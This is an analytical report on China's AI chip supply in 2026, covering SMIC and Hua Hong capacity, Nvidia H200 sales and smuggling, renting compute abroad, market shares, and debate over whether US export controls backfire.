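If the expansion were on schedule, SMIC's capacity would be growing faster than before, and chips from a second 7 nm foundry would soon reach customers. SMIC's results for the third quarter of 2026 give some evidence on its capacity. 凤凰网's *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026) goes through them in detail:

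| SMIC | Third quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.38 billion | $3.01 billion | $3.19 billion |
| Gross margin | 22.0% | 25.3% | 29.9% |
| Share of capacity in use | Not listed | 93.7% | 97.3% |
| Smartphones' share of wafer revenue | 21.5% | 16.9% | 14.3% |

SMIC breaks down its revenue by customers' products, region and wafer size, but not by process node, so the record revenue could come entirely from older chips. Zhao's explanation suggests this, since he credited demand for power chips, specialty memory and controllers, which AI data centres need in addition to AI processors. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, similarly concluded that in the first half of the year Chinese foundries had shown they could fill their factories and make money on older chips, but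 not that they had caught up in lithography or in making the most advanced chips.

SMIC is under American sanctions, so it has reasons to say little about advanced chips. An executive-level source told Nikkei that the company doesn't explicitly describe any of its facilities as advanced. Still, its accounts put some limits on the estimates. If SMIC sold 60,000 advanced wafers a month at $10,000 each, they would bring in $1.8 billion a quarter, more than half its revenue. It would be strange for Zhao to explain a record quarter without mentioning them.

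Smartphones' share may have fallen because SMIC moved wafers from phones to AI chips, or because phone sales were weak during the memory shortage. DIGITIMES reported that in August SMIC was considering reporting revenue from AI-related "peripheral chips" separately. These are presumably the supporting chips that Zhao described, so the figure would not show how many AI processors SMIC makes.

Capacity is a more direct measure. SMIC reports capacity in 200 mm wafers, and a 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area. Its monthly capacity rose from 1.097 million to 1.117 million 200 mm wafers in the third quarter, which equals about 9,000 more 300 mm wafers. According to AnySilicon, SMIC had added about 8,000 in the second quarter. To go from 20,000 to 100,000 advanced wafers a month, China would need to add 10,000 wafers of monthly capacity every quarter for two years, or 20,000 every quarter for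 one year. SMIC's growth across all its processes is slower than either rate, so other factories would have to contribute a great deal.

Some of SMIC's investment may not show up in these numbers. In the third quarter, the company spent $1.09 billion on its own factories and equipment and put $1.31 billion into associated companies that it didn't name. Some of its associates are investment funds, so this money did not necessarily go into chip factories.

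Hua Hong planned to have capacity for a few thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, two people told Reuters in March. Biren, a Chinese designer that lost access to TSMC after the United States blacklisted it in 2023, was preparing a test chip on the new line. TrendForce reported that Huawei planned to move some of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong. At the 25 chips per wafer in the example above, 3,000 wafers a month would be enough for 900,000 AI chips a year. A new line would probably start with much lower yields, and a 10 percent yield would give only about 260,000.

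There is little sign yet that Hua Hong has reached this goal. In August, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class foundry. Hua Hong's announced projects are for other products. One is a line in Wuxi for 55,000 wafers a month of specialty chips, due in January 2027. In November, *Hua Hong Grace eyes silicon photonics expansion* (Li, 2026) reported another, an expansion into power chips and chips that carry data as light.

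Hua Hong's accounts may not show when 7 nm production starts either. In September its listed company completed the share issue for its purchase of 97.5 percent of Huali Microelectronics (Chen, 2026, *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake*). TrendForce says the purchase covers Fab 5, which makes 40 to 55 nm chips, but the 7 nm work is at Fab 6. The first solid evidence may instead come from a laboratory buying a Biren chip and cutting it open.

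## How Chinese AI companies get computing power when chips are short

Zhipu and MiniMax, two of China's best-known AI start-ups, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their filings showed that both spent far more on cloud services than they earned, so investors were paying part of their computing costs. The big internet groups that own chips have plenty of money. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards from Nvidia, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The order is worth more than $35 billion at list prices.

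Nvidia can sell this card in China because it is weak enough to comply with American export rules. The 2022 rules set a threshold of 4,800 on the American measure of processing performance. If each card scores just under that, it can do at most 0.6 petaflops at 8 bits, and the whole order has at most as much 8-bit computing power as about 360,000 of Nvidia's B300s. That is about as much as Huawei's estimated output for 2026. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $40,000 each, 360,000 B300s would cost a buyer outside China $14.4 billion. The three Chinese companies would pay about 2.4 times as much for the same computing power, and they would also need more servers and electricity.

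### The options and what they cost

A company in China that has money but too few chips can choose among several sources, and most companies probably combine them.

| Option | Legal position in December 2026 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Buy Chinese chips | Legal in China, and the government encourages it | Too few chips, less mature software |
| Import Nvidia's H200 | Needs an American licence and Chinese approval | Nvidia has stopped shipping it to China |
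| Import weaker Nvidia cards | Allowed by American export rules | A buyer needs several to replace one good chip |
| Rent in China | Legal | The cloud company may be short of chips itself |
| Rent abroad | Subject to new American checks since November | A rule change can end access |
| Build a data centre abroad | Advanced American chips need a licence if the owner has its headquarters in China | The licence may never come |
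| Use smuggled hardware | Breaks American export law | Very high prices, risk of prosecution |

Prices on the unofficial market reflect how scarce good chips are. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times as much as a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Both figures come from one unnamed person who spoke to Reuters.

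The table compares these prices with recent prices of Huawei's chips. It assumes that the Blackwell server also has eight chips and that each performs like a B300.

| Chip | Price per chip, yuan | Yuan per petaflop at 8 bits | Yuan per TB/s of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei 910C | 110,000 | 138,000 | 34,000 |
| Huawei 950DT | 250,000 | 250,000 | 63,000 |
| Nvidia H200, unofficial | 750,000 | 375,000 | 156,000 |
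| Nvidia Blackwell, unofficial | 2,500,000 | 500,000–560,000 | 313,000 |

The Nvidia prices include the rest of the server, which exaggerates the difference but probably doesn't account for all of it. An unofficial Nvidia chip therefore looks like a poor buy. Some companies still buy them because they can't get enough Huawei chips, or because their programs run on Nvidia's software and would take months to move. A company training a large model may also doubt that a cluster of Chinese chips will complete the training.

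Buying Chinese chips is easier for developers who adapt their models to run on them. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips, according to *Ball game's over*, a June 2026 Brookings commentary. But large internet companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have a reason not to depend on Huawei, which competes with them in cloud computing and AI models. This helps explain why some of them design their own chips.

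Renting suits start-ups because an idle chip costs almost as much as a busy one. A 950DT bought for $37,000 and used around the clock for four years costs a little over $1 an hour, excluding electricity and the rest of the server. A start-up that used it a quarter of the time would pay more than $4 for each useful hour, whereas a cloud company can rent the idle hours to other customers. But Alibaba and Tencent also develop their own models, and may keep the best chips for themselves when supplies are short. Start-ups can also use state-backed computing centres, though many are unsuitable for training large models.

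### Two governments and one chip

When the United States stopped sales of the H20, the H200's weaker predecessor, in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. Washington reversed the decision in July, but Chinese authorities then told companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added this to its licensing rules in January, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had previously refused licences for such chips by default, but would now consider each application separately. The change covers the H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips, but not Blackwell.

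The arrangement also gave the American government a share of the money. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but chips for China first go to the United States, which charges a 25 percent tariff on them. The tariff on a $30,000 chip is $7,500.

The US government approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but by the middle of May Nvidia had not sold them any. Trump said the Chinese had not bought any "because they chose not to". The companies wanted the chips, but the Chinese government decided against the purchases.

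Brookings suggests several reasons for Beijing's refusal. Officials may accept somewhat weaker AI models for a few years in return for a stronger chip industry. China made a similar choice in the early 2000s, when it kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments until the Chinese company UnionPay had caught up with their better networks. Officials had also seen with the H20 that Washington might withdraw a chip as soon as Chinese companies had learned to use it well. The commentary adds that Chinese companies can do without American chips by adapting their models and chip designs. That last argument is hard to accept, given an order for 3 million weakened Nvidia cards.

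Beijing later relaxed its position somewhat. In July, The Information reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and the government wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for inference. Using the small import quota for training is sensible, since inference is less demanding and gives Chinese chipmakers a large domestic market.

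Some H200s then reached China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the three months to 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. One person told Reuters that several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each by early November.

Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so if that figure is right, approval could add about two thirds as much computing power as all the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

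The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If Nvidia had sold them all to China in the quarter to October, the $2.4 billion in its accounts would come to only $4,000 per chip. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in another quarter or under another country, or it may still own some of the chips and not yet have been paid for them. The unnamed sources may also have overestimated the number.

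On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and had not included any in its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had little reason to send more chips when so many were apparently stuck in Hong Kong. American policy still allowed licensed sales in December, so the need for Beijing's approval was the more immediate obstacle for the chips already in storage.

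### Renting chips outside China

A Chinese company can also use advanced Nvidia chips without importing them. A data centre in Malaysia buys the chips, and engineers in Beijing send it their programs and data over the internet. The distance hardly matters for training, and the finished model is small enough to send back as a file.

American export controls originally covered shipments of goods, not the rental of chips in data centres abroad. According to several reports that Brookings cites, data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia got American chips without a licence and leased them to companies like ByteDance and Alibaba. Building a data centre abroad was riskier for Chinese companies than renting one. By June the Commerce Department had announced that exports to any company headquartered in China needed a licence, even for data centres in other countries.

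In November the United States issued a rule to restrict renting computing power as well. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

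The rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries to identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to get these licences (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), or until about mid-February 2027.

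The new checks depend on data centres knowing who their customers are. A Chinese company could rent through a subsidiary or a reseller, so the rule requires data centres and exporters to look for direct and indirect Chinese ownership. Chips already installed in Southeast Asia will be harder to police than new shipments, because customers can log in to use them without any further export.

The amount of computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad is uncertain. Brookings judged in June that the reported evasion was marginal, but one company's purchases suggest that it could be much larger. Megaspeed, based in Singapore, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. At $40,000 per chip, $12 billion would buy 300,000 B300s, which have about as much computing power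 at 8-bit precision as 750,000 H100s. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 H100s by the same measure.

This is an upper limit, because some of the money probably went to older chips and other equipment, the deals may cover several years, and some of Megaspeed's customers may not be Chinese. But even a quarter of that amount, from a single supplier, would equal a fifth of Huawei's annual output.

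### Smuggled servers and the Senate hearing

Megaspeed was also a main subject of a Senate hearing on 3 December, at which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified. Huang had resigned in November and returned later that month. American authorities suspect that some of the chips Megaspeed bought went on to China itself, which would be smuggling, unlike renting out chips in Malaysia.

Huang told the senators that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). But he said that Nvidia had complied with all export controls and had not knowingly diverted chips. The smuggling happened further along the supply chain, among Nvidia's "customers' customers' customer", according to testimony quoted in *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (Associated Press, 2026).

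Nvidia's chips usually travel inside finished servers, which may stay in their boxes at a data centre for weeks or months. Until someone sets the servers up, an inspector can count the boxes but can't check over the network whether the chips are where they should be. When Nvidia investigated its shipments to Megaspeed, Megaspeed blocked some of the checks. Huang said Nvidia had the impression that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", and Nvidia's chief lawyer then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list.

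Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China and was still investigating, as is the Justice Department. The lack of proof is less reassuring because inspections are incomplete. Huang also has a commercial stake in the matter and a personal one, because he had a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The general admission that smuggling happens is more convincing, because Nvidia would have preferred to deny it. Huang didn't estimate how many chips were smuggled.

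The high prices in China suggest that smugglers meet only a small part of the demand. Eight B300s would cost about $320,000 at Epoch AI's assumed price, while a Blackwell server costs around $3 million on the unofficial Chinese market. If smugglers could bring in as many servers as buyers wanted, competition would push the price towards prices elsewhere. The price difference also makes each successful shipment extremely profitable, so the trade is unlikely to stop by itself.

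Congress may tighten the rules further. In his opening statement, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, treated smuggling, purchases through other countries and remote access as parts of one problem (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Two bills with support from both parties, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, would add controls on chip exports.

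### Who supplies the Chinese market

The most detailed count of AI chips shipped in China comes from the market research firm IDC, whose report on the first half of 2026 Reuters saw in October. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives the main results. The total of 2.008 million chips comes from AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investor's blog post. This is a weaker source, but the total is consistent with the numbers and shares for both Nvidia and Huawei. The table uses this total to estimate shipments for the smaller suppliers.

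| Supplier | Chips shipped in China, January to June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | About 140,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | About 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | About 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | About 60,000 | 3% |
| All others | About 380,000 | 19% |

The five named Chinese designers together have 47 percent. The others include six more Chinese companies that IDC tracks, so the total Chinese share is between 47 and 66 percent. This is consistent with Li's July headline, which put the share above half.

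IDC did not specify which Nvidia chips it counted or whether they include the B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). AdValorem says the count excludes both, but it cites the same Reuters report and is less reliable than 凤凰网. Few of the 678,000 chips can have been H200s, since Nvidia had sold none by mid-May. Most were probably weaker cards that comply with the export rules, perhaps along with leftover H20s and chips that arrived through unofficial channels. If so, Nvidia's share of the computing power shipped could be quite different from 34 percent.

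Other estimates of Nvidia's share of the Chinese market are much lower. Brookings put it at "exactly zero", which was true of the H200 at the time but not of Nvidia's chips in general. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40 percent of the market in 2025 and predicted that Nvidia would have 8 percent and Huawei 50 percent in 2026, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Bernstein can't be counting the same thing as IDC, because 678,000 chips would be 8 percent of a year's shipments only if China received 8.5 million, more than four times as many as IDC counted in half a year. Bernstein may be measuring revenue or a narrower group of chips.

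IDC's count also provides a check on Huawei's production. To reach the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects for 2026, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, 62 percent more than in the first. That is possible because the 950DT was not due until the last quarter. If Huawei shipped the same number and mix of chips in the second half as in the first, the total computing power of its chips for the year would be about a quarter lower than estimated. The best estimate for China would then fall from 3 percent of American output to 2.3 percent, close to the figure in The New York Times.

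Huawei's growth accounts for only part of the change in market shares. It shipped just over 300,000 chips in the first half of 2025, while Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million. If Nvidia had shipped 1.2 million again in 2026 and every other supplier had shipped what it actually did, Nvidia would have had 48 percent of the market and Huawei 23 percent. Nvidia's decline therefore added about 6 percentage points to Huawei's share.

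Chinese companies can supply half of their home market, despite their tiny share of world output, because American companies send so few of their chips to China. The estimated 2026 output of all Chinese designers equals about 1.1 million H100s, compared with about 36.5 million for American designers. If the Americans sent 3 percent of their output to China, each side would have half of the Chinese market. If they sent nothing, Chinese companies would have the whole market, but China would get only half as much new computing power.

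## How much of the lag the export controls explain

Tobin wrote that American export controls had slowed China's chipmakers but also strengthened Beijing's determination to do without foreign technology. Judging either claim requires an estimate of what China would have made without the controls.

How much of the lag the export controls explain depends on whether "Chinese chips" means chips designed in China or chips made there. Until 2020, TSMC made the advanced chips that Huawei designed. According to STEEL Team and colleagues, Huawei was the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process and, with Apple, among the first for its 5 nm process. Huawei would almost certainly have stayed with TSMC if the United States had allowed it, and SMIC would then have had few AI chips to make.

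| What one counts | In 2026, with the controls | Probable result without them |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power sold in China | Limited by both governments | Much more, mostly from Nvidia |
| AI chips that Chinese companies design | About 3 percent of American output, by computing power | Faster chips, and probably more of them, made by TSMC |
| AI chips that Chinese factories make | Somewhat less than 3 percent | Perhaps even fewer |

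McGuire notes that Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls. Even without the controls, that share would be lower today because Nvidia's sales elsewhere have grown so much. But a tenth of Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 would still be 2.3 million H100-equivalents, about twice what all Chinese designers together will make.

TSMC made Huawei's 2020 flagship phone chip at 5 nm. After Huawei lost access to TSMC, SMIC made its 2023 flagship at 7 nm. For AI chips, Huawei got more than 2.9 million TSMC dies through Sophgo, enough for its whole output in 2024 and 2025. The controls are therefore the main reason Chinese-designed chips are slower than Nvidia's. Their effect on the number of chips is less clear, since without them Huawei would have had to compete with Nvidia for TSMC's packaging lines.

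It is harder to tell how much the controls have held back Chinese factories.

### The EUV machine SMIC never received

The United States had no direct way to stop ASML from selling SMIC a $150 million EUV machine, so it pressed the Dutch government. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes several meetings between American and Dutch defence officials and a personal appeal from Secretary of State Mike Pompeo to the Dutch prime minister. ASML's export licence expired unused on 30 June 2019, and the Dutch government did not renew it.

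One EUV machine would not have changed China's output much. If a 5 nm-class wafer needs 12 EUV exposures, a machine that makes 100 exposures an hour and runs 80 percent of the time can process about 4,900 wafers a month. SMIC lost more by missing the chance to learn on that machine and then buy dozens more.

Some direct evidence suggests that the lack of EUV machines held SMIC back. Zafar's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted* includes a translation of a letter that Liang Mong-Song, SMIC's co-chief executive, wrote to the board in December 2020. Liang said that SMIC had finished developing its 7 nm process and was working on the eight hardest technologies for 5 nm and 3 nm, but could begin full development only when an EUV machine arrived. Liang was threatening to resign and had reason to present the work favourably, but SMIC has still not reached 5 nm.

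SMIC's earlier pace gives a rough idea of when it would have got there with EUV:

| Process | First foreign volume production | SMIC | SMIC's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nm | By 2015 (Samsung) | 2019 | About 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 (TSMC) | By 2022 | About 4 years |
| 5 nm | 2020 (TSMC) | Not by the end of 2026 | More than 6 years |

SMIC could stay four years behind TSMC at 7 nm because TSMC had also made its first 7 nm chips without EUV. With the same lag at 5 nm, SMIC would have started production in 2024. By this estimate, the controls have added about two years to the four-year lag, and they add another year for every year that SMIC goes without a 5 nm process. The estimate does not count N+3 as 5 nm, because it is only about as dense as TSMC's 6 nm-class process. It may overstate the controls' effect, since it assumes that SMIC would have learned to use EUV as quickly as it learned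 older methods.

Predictions of what SMIC could not do without EUV have often been too strong. eeNews Europe's *ASML delays Chinese delivery of EUV lithography tool* said that SMIC needed EUV to make 7 nm chips. In January 2024 Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, expected that SMIC would be unable to make anything more advanced in commercial volumes. "The yield is going to kill you," he said, according to Fortune's *US chipmaking gear helped make chip in Huawei Mate 60 Pro phone* (2024). SMIC now makes enough N+3 chips for a flagship phone, but Wennink was right that poor yields would be a serious problem, especially for large AI dies.

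### What the comparison with TSMC can show

STEEL Team and colleagues use their comparison of SMIC's N+3 with TSMC's N6 to examine the effect of export controls, because TSMC can buy any machine and SMIC can't. SMIC achieves a similar density, but with more steps and at a higher cost.

SMIC and TSMC also differ in experience, customers and scale. The laboratory attributes the lack of faster cells in Huawei's chip to SMIC's smaller customer base and China's more limited design software. TSMC had also processed far more wafers at 7 nm, which gave its engineers more data on what causes defects.

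The effect of inexperience is easier to see at 7 nm, where both TSMC and SMIC have worked without EUV. TSMC used a 7 nm process without EUV to make Nvidia's A100, a very large AI chip released in 2020. SMIC's N+2 is in the same class, and its finest wires are no closer together than those in TSMC's N6. Yet estimates of SMIC's yield for Ascend dies are as low as 5 to 20 percent. The lack of EUV machines can't explain poor yields on N+2, but inexperience or other export controls can, since the October 2022 rules also cut off American parts and services for advanced Chinese factories.

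On N+3 the lack of EUV matters directly. SMIC needs quadruple patterning for wires that are just within reach of a single EUV exposure.

Estimates of the overall gap depend heavily on yields. IFP calculated that in 2025 the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity for advanced logic wafers, after adjusting for quality. At assumed yields of 12.5 percent in China and 60 percent elsewhere, the advantage in working silicon was 170 to 180 times, almost five times as large. If SMIC gets a 35 percent yield on the Ascend 950's smaller dies, as seems possible, the difference in yields would widen the gap by a factor of only 1.7.

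The controls also restrict design software. Huawei cannot buy the leading American tools because it is on the Entity List, but it has designed several phone chips with its own software. The software restrictions seem to be a smaller handicap than the missing chipmaking machines.

### Causes older than the controls

Of China's two main foundries, Hua Hong dates from the 1990s and SMIC from 2000, but in 2019 eeNews Europe described SMIC as having been stuck at about 28 nm for years. Some state money also went to failed projects such as Hongxin.

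According to Zafar, SMIC then went from 28 nm to 7 nm in about three years under Liang, who brought 200 engineers with him. This suggests that, at least down to 7 nm, SMIC had lacked know-how more than machines or money.

Chinese factories also lacked customers. EqualOcean, a business news site, reports that SMIC's income in Liang's time fell short of its chairman's expectations. Chip designers who could use TSMC had little reason to accept SMIC's older process, and AI companies that could buy Nvidia chips had little reason to rewrite their software for Huawei's. Chinese memory makers had the same problem, since Chinese customers could buy HBM from Samsung until the controls of December 2024.

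However, the United States also had restrictions in place before 2019. In the early 2000s the Commerce Department talked of keeping China "two generations behind" in processors, according to CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*. These earlier controls may therefore have caused some of SMIC's original lag, although CSIS says they also made China try harder.

### Do the controls help Chinese chipmakers?

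The controls removed only one of the older obstacles, Chinese buyers' preference for foreign chips. Without Nvidia's best products, AI companies had to order more from Huawei and its domestic competitors. These orders fund new designs, and the AI companies' engineers find faults in Huawei's software. Developers who have switched may not return to Nvidia, because changing platforms is slow and expensive, as ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) points out.

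Jensen Huang argues that the export controls gave Nvidia's Chinese competitors an opening. In an interview quoted by ABC News, he said that Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls and that its Chinese competitors have since become "giants". The Brookings commentary concludes that American companies have lost the market and will not get it back.

Chan (2026), one of the analysts Tobin quoted, gave a House committee a more balanced account in April. China had been building a chip industry for decades, but losing access to TSMC and EUV machines, followed by the rules of 2022 and 2023, made self-sufficiency a priority across the whole supply chain. Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chip development later. Chan still supports controls on the most advanced chips and machines.

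Feith replies that Beijing would have favoured Chinese companies anyway. China became strong in high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and drones without comparable American controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also notes that China's drive for self-reliance began long before the chip controls, and reports signs that the government will make customers keep using Huawei whatever the United States sells.

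The Brookings commentary's own comparison with payment cards supports this reply, since no American rule had restricted Visa or Mastercard. Mastercard processed its first domestic payment in China only in 2024, twelve years after China lost a trade case over card payments.

The reply fits AI chips less well. China had targets for its chip industry from 2014, yet it let Nvidia keep at least 90 percent of the market until the United States intervened. Perhaps it had no good Chinese alternative to protect. But Beijing told companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 only after Washington had banned its sale to China and then allowed it again.

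In December 2025 McGuire called that refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. Beijing then also held back the much better H200, and in July 2026 it was reportedly willing to allow only limited numbers. This looks more like a lasting policy, though Feith suggests that some officials may be holding out for Blackwells. Chinese experts disagree too. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a camp that wants to buy the best foreign chips so that Chinese AI doesn't fall further behind.

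The argument about supply is more convincing. Suppose Chinese companies want 5 million chips and Huawei can make 1.5 million. Even if Nvidia sold them 3 million, Huawei would still sell everything it made. Huawei has been in roughly this position in 2026, so IFP is probably right that American chips would mostly add to China's supply. Chan also sees manufacturing capacity as the main bottleneck, so the two sides largely agree about the present.

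But competition would also limit what Huawei can charge. The price of a 910C has risen by about 20,000 yuan this year. On a million chips, that would be 20 billion yuan, or almost $3 billion. Some of the increase may cover higher costs, but Huawei can put the rest into new designs and factories. So the loss of a competitor can affect how many chips Huawei makes later, even if it sells every chip it makes now.

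Nearly everyone in this debate has a stake in it:

| Who | Position | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | The controls cost American companies the market and helped their rivals | Nvidia wants to sell in China |
| Brookings commentary | The separation is permanent, and wider controls would isolate American companies | Google donates to the institution, which says donations don't influence its authors |
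| Chan | Controls slow China now but may strengthen it later | Works at the same institution |
| McGuire | Controls on machines keep Huawei far behind | Worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, which wrote the 2022 rules |
| IFP | Selling chips would not slow China's chipmakers | Campaigns for tighter controls on machines |
| Feith | Looser controls would help China become self-reliant | Testified in favour of several bills to tighten them |
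| Eric Xu of Huawei | The controls strengthened China's chip industry | Huawei gains customers without Nvidia, and gains again if Washington decides that controls are futile |

Xu's remark comes from *Huawei chairman says US sanctions unintentionally triggered China's massive semiconductor supply chain* (2026). *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state press, cites analysts who expect tighter controls to limit access to advanced computing power and also to speed up the move to Chinese chips.

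### Output now and capability in ten years

Wafer capacity, yields and memory supply show how the controls affect output in 2026 and 2027, but they are little help in predicting whether China will be stronger in the mid-2030s.

In the longer term, the controls may speed up domestic production. Chinese toolmakers had 10 to 15 percent of their home market before the controls and 35 percent in 2025. SemiAnalysis expected the memory maker CXMT to increase its HBM production more than fiftyfold in 2026, soon after the United States cut off foreign supplies of HBM. But the state was already funding both industries, and CXMT must have begun its work on HBM before the ban.

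*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the most careful study of the question, examines an older rule, the American restrictions from 2007 on goods that China's military might use. The United States had proposed controls on 77 categories of products but dropped 18. The study compares Chinese companies that had imported the controlled products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones. The first group's imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by about 90 percent. Its research spending rose by 49 percent and its patent applications by 41 percent, relative to the other group. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods more than quadrupled their patent applications for related technologies.

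This is good evidence that controls make companies try harder. Total imports of the controlled goods also fell by 55 percent, so the companies had not simply found other foreign sellers. But the evidence concerns patents rather than finished products. The two groups of products also differed somewhat, because the United States decided which ones to drop partly by whether other countries sold them. The response came mainly from companies that the state did not own, whereas state-backed companies do much of China's advanced chipmaking.

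Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how American policy and Chinese production could together affect computing power. The table gives the American lead in 2030, measured as the computing power installed in the United States divided by the computing power available to Chinese companies, including from chips they rent abroad.

| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
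|---|---|---|
| China may rent American computing power through large US cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement against renting, smuggling and H200 sales | 17 times | 5 times |

These figures can also be used to test the claim that the controls backfire. If strict enforcement were certain to make Chinese production grow quickly, and a looser policy were certain to keep it slow, the United States would lead by a factor of 5 under either policy. If the policy had any weaker effect on Chinese production, the expected American lead would be larger under strict enforcement. On these estimates, the controls could therefore backfire completely by 2030 only if they had this extreme an effect. The result could be different after 2030, because new factories keep producing for many years.

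The value of a temporary lead depends on when AI matters most. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, quoted by the American law and economics institute ICLE, expects the restrictions to help China win in the long term unless AI has a major effect soon. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, and wants the United States to also invest more in its own industry.

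### Stockpiles and loopholes

Huawei's output grew quickly in 2024 and 2025, but it depended on foreign dies and memory. The growth therefore shows that foreign parts got past the controls, not that Chinese factories had overcome them.

Machines make the effect of export controls harder to see for longer than parts do, because a factory can use them for many years. SMIC ordered $1.2 billion of DUV machines in the twelve months to March 2021, according to ASML (2021), while the EUV sale remained blocked. Chipmakers can also rush to buy machines before a new rule takes effect, so the rule may not limit output until several years later. Comparing production just before and after the rule would miss most of its effect.

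China still gets some equipment legally. Feith told the Senate that American toolmakers could sell to China from sites in other countries, and that Japanese and Dutch suppliers filled many of the remaining gaps. Washington also shelved a rule that would have extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by a listed one. Western controls on the Soviet Union had similar problems. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that the growing list of restricted goods weakened enforcement, and that the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies.

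Smuggled chips weaken both effects of the controls that Tobin's article describes. Feith cites an estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, most likely about 660,000, or a third of the country's computing power. These chips eased the shortage that the controls were meant to create. They also let some Chinese companies keep using Nvidia chips, which reduced the pressure to make Huawei's chips and software work. Stricter enforcement would probably do more immediate damage to Chinese AI companies and help Chinese chipmakers more.
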